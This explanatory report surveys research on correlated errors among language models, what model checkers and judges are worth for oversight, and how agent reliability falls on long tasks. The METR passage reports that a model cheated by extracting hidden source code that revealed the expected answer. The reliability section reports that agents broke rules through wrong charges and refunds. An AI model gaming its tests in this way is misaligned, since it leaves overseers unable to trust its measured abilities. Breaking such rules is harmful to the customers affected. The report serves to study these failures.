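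Researchers could help settle the question by repeating McCoy and colleagues' comparisons on current models, using new pairs of common and rare tasks at every level of reasoning effort. If models did equally well on both versions even without reasoning, training would have removed the weakness. If rare tasks caused more errors only when reasoning was limited, the weakness would remain, and users would need to allow enough reasoning to avoid the extra errors.

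## Do models share their mistakes with each other and with people?

Language models from different companies often get the same questions wrong, and often choose the same wrong answer. In one test, a panel of nine models from seven developers was worth only about two independent judges. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every model, but any overlap limits how well one model can check another. People and models make some of the same kinds of mistakes, but tend to make them on different questions.

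### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two judges each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the second judge will also be wrong on about 10 of the first judge's 100 errors and can catch the other 90 or so. If both are wrong on the same 100 cases, the second judge can't catch any of the first judge's errors.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures where a pair of judges falls between these extremes. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. If both judges have an error rate of e, they are both wrong on a share of cases equal to e² + ρe(1 − e). With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.68, both are wrong on 7.1% of cases, so the second judge is also wrong on about 71 of every 100 cases the first gets wrong.

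For a larger panel, the effective number of independent judges is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of judges. The formula comes from averaging. The average of N independent estimates has 1/N of the variance of a single estimate. If the errors are correlated, the average has (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of that variance, and the formula gives the number of independent judges who would do equally well. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Adding more judges can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is about 1.5.

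| Error correlation | First judge's 100 errors that the second repeats | Ten judges are worth | Unlimited judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 19 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 71 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). It is the average correlation between copies of the same model, for four small open models answering two-option questions about common misconceptions. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten judges drawn from different models would be worth about 2.2 independent judges. Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again, but much less than asking someone whose errors are unrelated.

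### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

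| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, especially on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models from different developers choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

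Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because models that give the right answer appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes suited job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if every firm had chosen at random. Shared errors explain only part of the difference. If all 20 firms had ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have gotten no interview.

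### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured the value of a panel of models. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

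The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

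The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, so their unanimous agreement was weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

Using models from different developers barely lowered the correlation, which averaged 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

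Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model's "error" could be a reasonable reading that most people didn't share. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of nine models was still worth only 2.7 judges. Most of those models are now out of date, and nobody has published the same measurement for the frontier models of late 2026.

### Forecasts that miss together

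In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

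Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so these leaks don't explain the result. The check would miss questions where only one or two models had learned the outcome.

A more serious problem is that forecasters' errors are correlated even if they share no misjudgments, because their forecasts are all measured against the same unpredictable outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, each typically missing the true 50% by 20 percentage points, independently of the other. The correlation between their errors would still be about 0.86 (0.25/(0.25 + 0.04)).

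The Metaculus forecasters' results allow an estimate of how much of the correlation between the models' errors comes from unpredictable outcomes. The average squared error was 0.084 for the human crowd and 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Even if nobody could have done better than the crowd, such outcomes would account for only about half of the models' squared error and a correlation of about 0.5. The models must therefore have shared something else, possibly missing information rather than poor judgment, since they received only the question and its background, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

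Newer models may be as similar to each other as older ones. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose models in a 2025 forecasting tournament made closely correlated predictions. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained further for the task differed more from the rest.

Models with correlated errors can still make a useful crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But that study had only 31 questions, so it could have detected only a large difference.

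### Does preference training make models err alike?

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to training on human preferences. They compared versions of the same model from before and after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one, without a separate model to score answers.

| | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
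|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The third comparison is the least informative, because a model that scores 54.3% on two-option questions answers mostly at random, and random answers are nearly independent. The two Tulu comparisons are better evidence that DPO caused the increase.

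However, these correlations are between copies of one model. They show that DPO makes a model repeat its own answers more consistently, so more of its errors become systematic. To test whether DPO also makes models from different companies more alike, researchers would need to measure the correlation between two unrelated models before and after each goes through DPO.

Consistency also has benefits. The larger Tulu model became about ten points more accurate at the same step. Users can make a model less consistent by raising its temperature, but setting it too high also makes the model less accurate. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 fell to 0.21, and accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

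### How much comes from hard questions?

Two models may get the same question wrong simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that estimates of excess agreement depend on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Each model has a 95% chance of getting each of the 800 easy questions right and a 20% chance on each of the 200 hard ones, and their errors on any given question are independent. Both models have an overall accuracy of 80%. They will both be wrong on about 130 questions, nearly all of them hard, and their error correlation will be 0.56. If all the questions were equally difficult and the models had the same accuracy, we would expect both to be wrong on only 40 (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000).

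Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for how difficult each question is and how tempting each wrong answer is. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank but did not disappear. The models there fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them, which suggests that some of their shared errors come from shared origins.

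The adjustment can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that reveal it look hard, and the adjustment removes the evidence that the models share it. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the correlation almost vanished. It reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

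Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people had disagreed about them, as a separate measure of difficulty. The panel's accuracy was 22 points below what independent judges with the same error rates would have achieved, and difficulty for people explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. With finer groups it explained 13.5%, and up to about a third on the other datasets. Many of the items that models failed together were therefore not especially hard for people. The question that 15 of 18 models failed in the test by Kelly and colleagues may be another example, although nobody has tried it on people.

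The objection considerably weakens the claim that models err alike because companies train them in similar ways, and the Helm data can't settle whether that claim is true. But the objection doesn't make a second model any more useful as a checker. If two models fail the same question because it is hard for both, neither can correct the other. The raw correlation, which is high, is therefore the right measure for judging whether one model can check another.

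### Do people also err together?

The best available comparison uses human labels for the same sentence pairs. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each pair and found that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. The formula gives an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 for people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine models.

The method favors people because it treats the most common human label as correct. If most people share a misconception about an item, the method treats that misconception as the right answer and doesn't count their shared error. Careless slips also lower the correlation between people, although carelessness is undesirable in a panel of judges.

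Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that figure comes from earlier research on other questions. It can't be compared directly with the models' 0.77, which depends partly on how predictable the events were.

On some tasks, people clearly make the same mistakes. About half of people give the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. All nine practitioners in De Silva and colleagues' maintenance test failed the same 12 questions, far more shared failures than expected by chance. The evidence that people's errors are less correlated than models' is therefore limited to one type of task.

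### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models go wrong on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

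The human answers came from more than 1,700 people, and the model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solved the puzzle correctly. They had a language model suggest changes to a few lines and kept any version that produced exactly the same wrong grid. The changed lines showed what rule the person or model might have followed.

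In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the rest blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that colors the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts that the method could reproduce | 49% | 51% to 63% |
| Of these, rule based on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency | 45% | 43% to 64% |
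| Of these, rule that fits some of the examples but not all | 21% | 20% to 40% |

Both people and models also tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. The researchers trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, but the classifiers did only moderately well. They were not reliably better than chance at telling human errors from those of the two model setups that were more accurate than people.

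These similarities apply to about half of the errors. The method can only reproduce answers that are a few changes away from the correct solution, and the errors it leaves out may differ more. Another language model sorted the errors into types, which adds some uncertainty.

Even so, people and models mostly struggled with different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates across 400 puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between the model setups it was 0.49 to 0.82, though three of the four setups were the same model at different levels of effort. Kelly and colleagues found that, on their easy questions, the abilities that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models.

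Other tasks give mixed results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower accuracy in both people and models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models repeated strings of digits and often made different mistakes even when they failed on the same string. In one setup, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically changed a digit or two in the middle, which people rarely did.

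### When models exaggerate a human bias

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also learn people's biases. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested this with a classic problem about ordering stock. A shop sells a product for 12 francs and has to order before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Unsold units are worthless. The most profitable order is the quantity q for which

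probability that demand is at most q = (price − cost) / price

If each unit costs 9 francs, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the best order is 75 units. If each costs 3 francs, it is 0.75 and the best order is 225. People tend to order too many of the first product and too few of the second, as if drawn toward the average demand of about 150. These are the average orders:

| | Unit cost 9 francs | Unit cost 3 francs |
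|---|---|---|
| Best order | 75 | 225 |
| People | 134 | 177 |
| GPT-4 | 175 | 182 |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 176 |
| LLaMA-8B | 158 | 148 |

With the expensive product, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and people ordered 59 too many, so GPT-4's error was 70% larger. The best order makes an average profit of about 114 francs per round. The typical human order makes about 45, while GPT-4's typical order loses about 85.

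GPT-4 did slightly better than people with the cheap product, so the study doesn't show that models exaggerate the bias in general. All three models ordered more of the expensive product than average demand, so a pull toward that average can't fully explain their errors on it. According to the researcher Chen Zhi, GPT-4 would calculate the right amount to order in its reasoning and then change it to adjust for risk. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000, so the people and models were tested separately.

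All three models are long out of date, and a current model could calculate the best order. In CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen recommends that companies put the formula in the instructions, which improved the models' orders. Chen also reports that biases persist in newer models, sometimes for different reasons, but the article gives no figures.

### Choosing a checker

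The best checker for a model's work is usually a capable model from another family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems and judge their own and one another's solutions. They measured how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family.

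A checker helps less when it shares the solver's errors. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 66.5 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted answers are right. If the checker shares most of the solver's errors and accepts 90% of the wrong answers, only about 71% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 70% without a checker.

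The same problem affects models that grade other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own developer. Switching to a different type of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized grading model.

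A checker's skill matters as well as how different it is from the model it checks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how well models found 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from a third company, was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work. Some records of Claude's reviews were incomplete. Because the errors were planted, the study doesn't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

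A person may be a more useful check on a model than a second model is, even if the person makes more errors. If a model and its checker are each wrong on 10% of cases, a checker with an error correlation of 0.4 repeats 46 of every 100 errors the model makes, while one with a correlation of 0.1 repeats only 19. Nobody has measured this correlation between people and current frontier models across ordinary work, but the puzzle results suggest that it is lower than the correlation between models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who duplicates them. It also cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when it was told to be overconfident.

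This advantage depends on the person forming a separate opinion. Someone who reads the model's answer first may adopt its mistake, which makes their errors more correlated. The Dutch radiologists who screened mammograms avoided this by each reading the images without knowing the other's opinion. People can check a model the same way by writing down their own answer before reading the model's.

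## Do small errors add up over long tasks?

Language models, like people, fail more often on longer tasks, but accumulated small errors explain only part of this. Agents also fail because they choose the wrong approach, and they fail some tasks on every attempt. The tasks they can complete have quickly become longer. In early 2025 the best model completed about half of the software tasks that take an expert an hour, and by late 2026 the best models had reached tasks that take about a working week.

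### The compounding argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks that models that write one token at a time become very unreliable when their answers are long. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, whatever came before it. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. Panko applied the same formula to spreadsheets.

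The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of being wrong. Clustered errors spoil fewer answers. Suppose a model does 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong, making 100 errors in total. About 37 tasks will be error-free if the errors fall at random, compared with 90 if they all fall in the ten hardest tasks.

Many departures from the expected text are also harmless. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the model that wrote "New York City" instead of "Queens" still gave a correct birthplace for Feynman.

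Models can also correct themselves. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs 90% of those errors, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90% (0.999^100). If it also spoils 0.5% of its correct steps by trying to repair them, that chance falls to about 55%.

LeCun could reply that e counts only the errors that a model never repairs. That preserves the formula, but then e isn't the model's ordinary error rate. There is also no reason to expect this e to be the same at every step, so only measurements can show how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

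### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides the best-known measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

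success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The task must also be a connected piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

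| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% |

The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR then corrected a calculation error, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and any result above 16 hours on that set is unreliable.

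Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

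### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

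Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon for any success rate p, which is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5):

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
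| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's 15. Its predictions are less accurate for later language models. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, where METR's figure is 25, and 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6, where METR's figure is about one hour.

Some of that gap may come from measurement error. METR (2026) found that errors in the estimated task lengths lower the 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models.

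People don't fit a constant failure rate either. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 12.5% and 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it.)

Ord suggests that people may be better than models at repairing earlier mistakes, but also offers the less interesting explanation that the human figures combine people of different ability. If half of them had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half had one of 12 hours, the group would complete 52% of 1.5-hour tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks, even though each person's failure rate was constant. METR's participants had similar success rates.

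### Why short tasks are riskier than the half-life implies

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, the new curve has an extra number, k, and can be written as

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while for people it was about 0.37. The table shows the effect for an agent and a person who both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

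| | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 22% |

Agents are therefore more likely to succeed at long tasks than the compounding argument implies, but less likely to succeed at short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is 37 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under the compounding argument.

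Neither figure is reliable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, yet it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result.

It is also unclear whether people still have an advantage on the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, models' success rates fall with task length about as gradually as people's do. But Ord reports that Opus 4.5 had a similar k to other models, and he doesn't know how to reconcile this with the unusually large gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons.

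### Are long tasks longer or just harder?

Tasks that take people longer may also be more difficult at every step, so a success rate that falls with task length doesn't prove that errors accumulate. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve steps. It treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, as in chess ratings, and uses the task's length, t, as the task's strength. An agent of strength h then succeeds with probability h/(h + t). This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes better than the half-life model does.

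Other evidence also points to difficulty, rather than length alone, as the reason models fail at long tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. If every minute carried the same risk of error, the 30-minute tasks should have been clearly harder than the two-minute ones.

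GPT-5's results on individual tasks are even harder to explain by accumulated slips. METR reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved.

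In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs three times each, then examined the 243 failures by hand. The models failed most often in deciding how to repair the faulty code, for example by fixing only part of the problem or rewriting too much, and seldom because they couldn't find it. They also relied too heavily on users' guesses about the cause. An agent that chooses the wrong repair can carry out every later step correctly and still fail.

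The tests occasionally counted correct repairs as failures. The repairs were also fairly short, with 91 of the 100 estimated to take an experienced engineer under an hour. All three models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now out of date.

### Long tasks at work

Agents do less well on the work that companies give them than on METR's main set of tasks, which has clear instructions and results that software can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives figures on how the company's own staff use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

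*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, which put the best 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Those ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare the best model anywhere with the models the companies were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41. Some internal requests may also have been impossible or unclear, whereas METR designs its tasks to be solvable. Even so, a 30-fold difference suggests that METR's horizons describe well-specified software tasks rather than work in general.

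Work that requires judgment is even harder for models. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

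### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers can lengthen a puzzle without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

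The models solved the short versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain length. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

The results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so Claude's training data probably contained far more solutions to it.

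A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test's design. The solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. The river puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so no model could have solved it. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that printed the moves for 15 disks.

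The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the versions it covers, but the objection about output limits explains only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks would take about 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write. A solution for ten disks would take only about 10,000 tokens, yet the models also failed at that size.

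A later experiment showed that even a small model can complete a very long puzzle with the right procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, included the strategy in each request, and had the model vote on each move by answering repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. Without the voting, a model that made just one error per 100,000 moves would have had only about a 1 in 36,000 chance of finishing without a mistake.

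The voting worked because the model's mistakes on single moves were mostly random and the researchers already knew the strategy. Most long tasks also can't be divided so neatly.

### Noticing mistakes and keeping track

Early models were poor at correcting themselves without help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to grade-school math problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, because it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed mistakes.

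Developers have since trained models by rewarding correct final answers, and these models often reject an approach and try another. Agents also get feedback that GPT-4 didn't have in that experiment, such as a program crashing, though nothing similar alerts them to a wrong number in an essay. Longer time horizons probably reflect both fewer errors and better recovery, but we can't separate the two using METR's success rates.

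An uncorrected mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which is worse than the compounding argument assumes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arora and colleagues had models keep a running total over many steps. The models made more errors when the record of earlier steps contained more errors, and larger models had the same problem. Reasoning before each answer largely removed this effect. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

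A long record can itself make a model less reliable. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study, gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. The models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse than with no documents at all. Those models are now out of date, but *Context Rot*, published by the software company Chroma in 2025, tested 18 newer ones and found that they too became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying text.

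This matters for agents because everything they read and do adds to their input, so an instruction from the start of a job may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time it applies.

### More accurate, but not much more reliable

Agents can also succeed more often on average without becoming much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

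They scored the agents on twelve measures in four groups:

| | What the measures cover | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with the first two, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded |
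| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success and separates successes from failures | Confidence matched success better in newer models, but on GAIA it did not separate successes from failures any better |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious this was | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

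Part of this lag may come from the consistency score, (2p − 1)², which is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. An agent that is learning to do hard tasks can therefore look less reliable than one that can't do them. But the score can't explain why rewording the instructions still caused failures, or why agents' confidence on GAIA was no better at identifying their mistakes.

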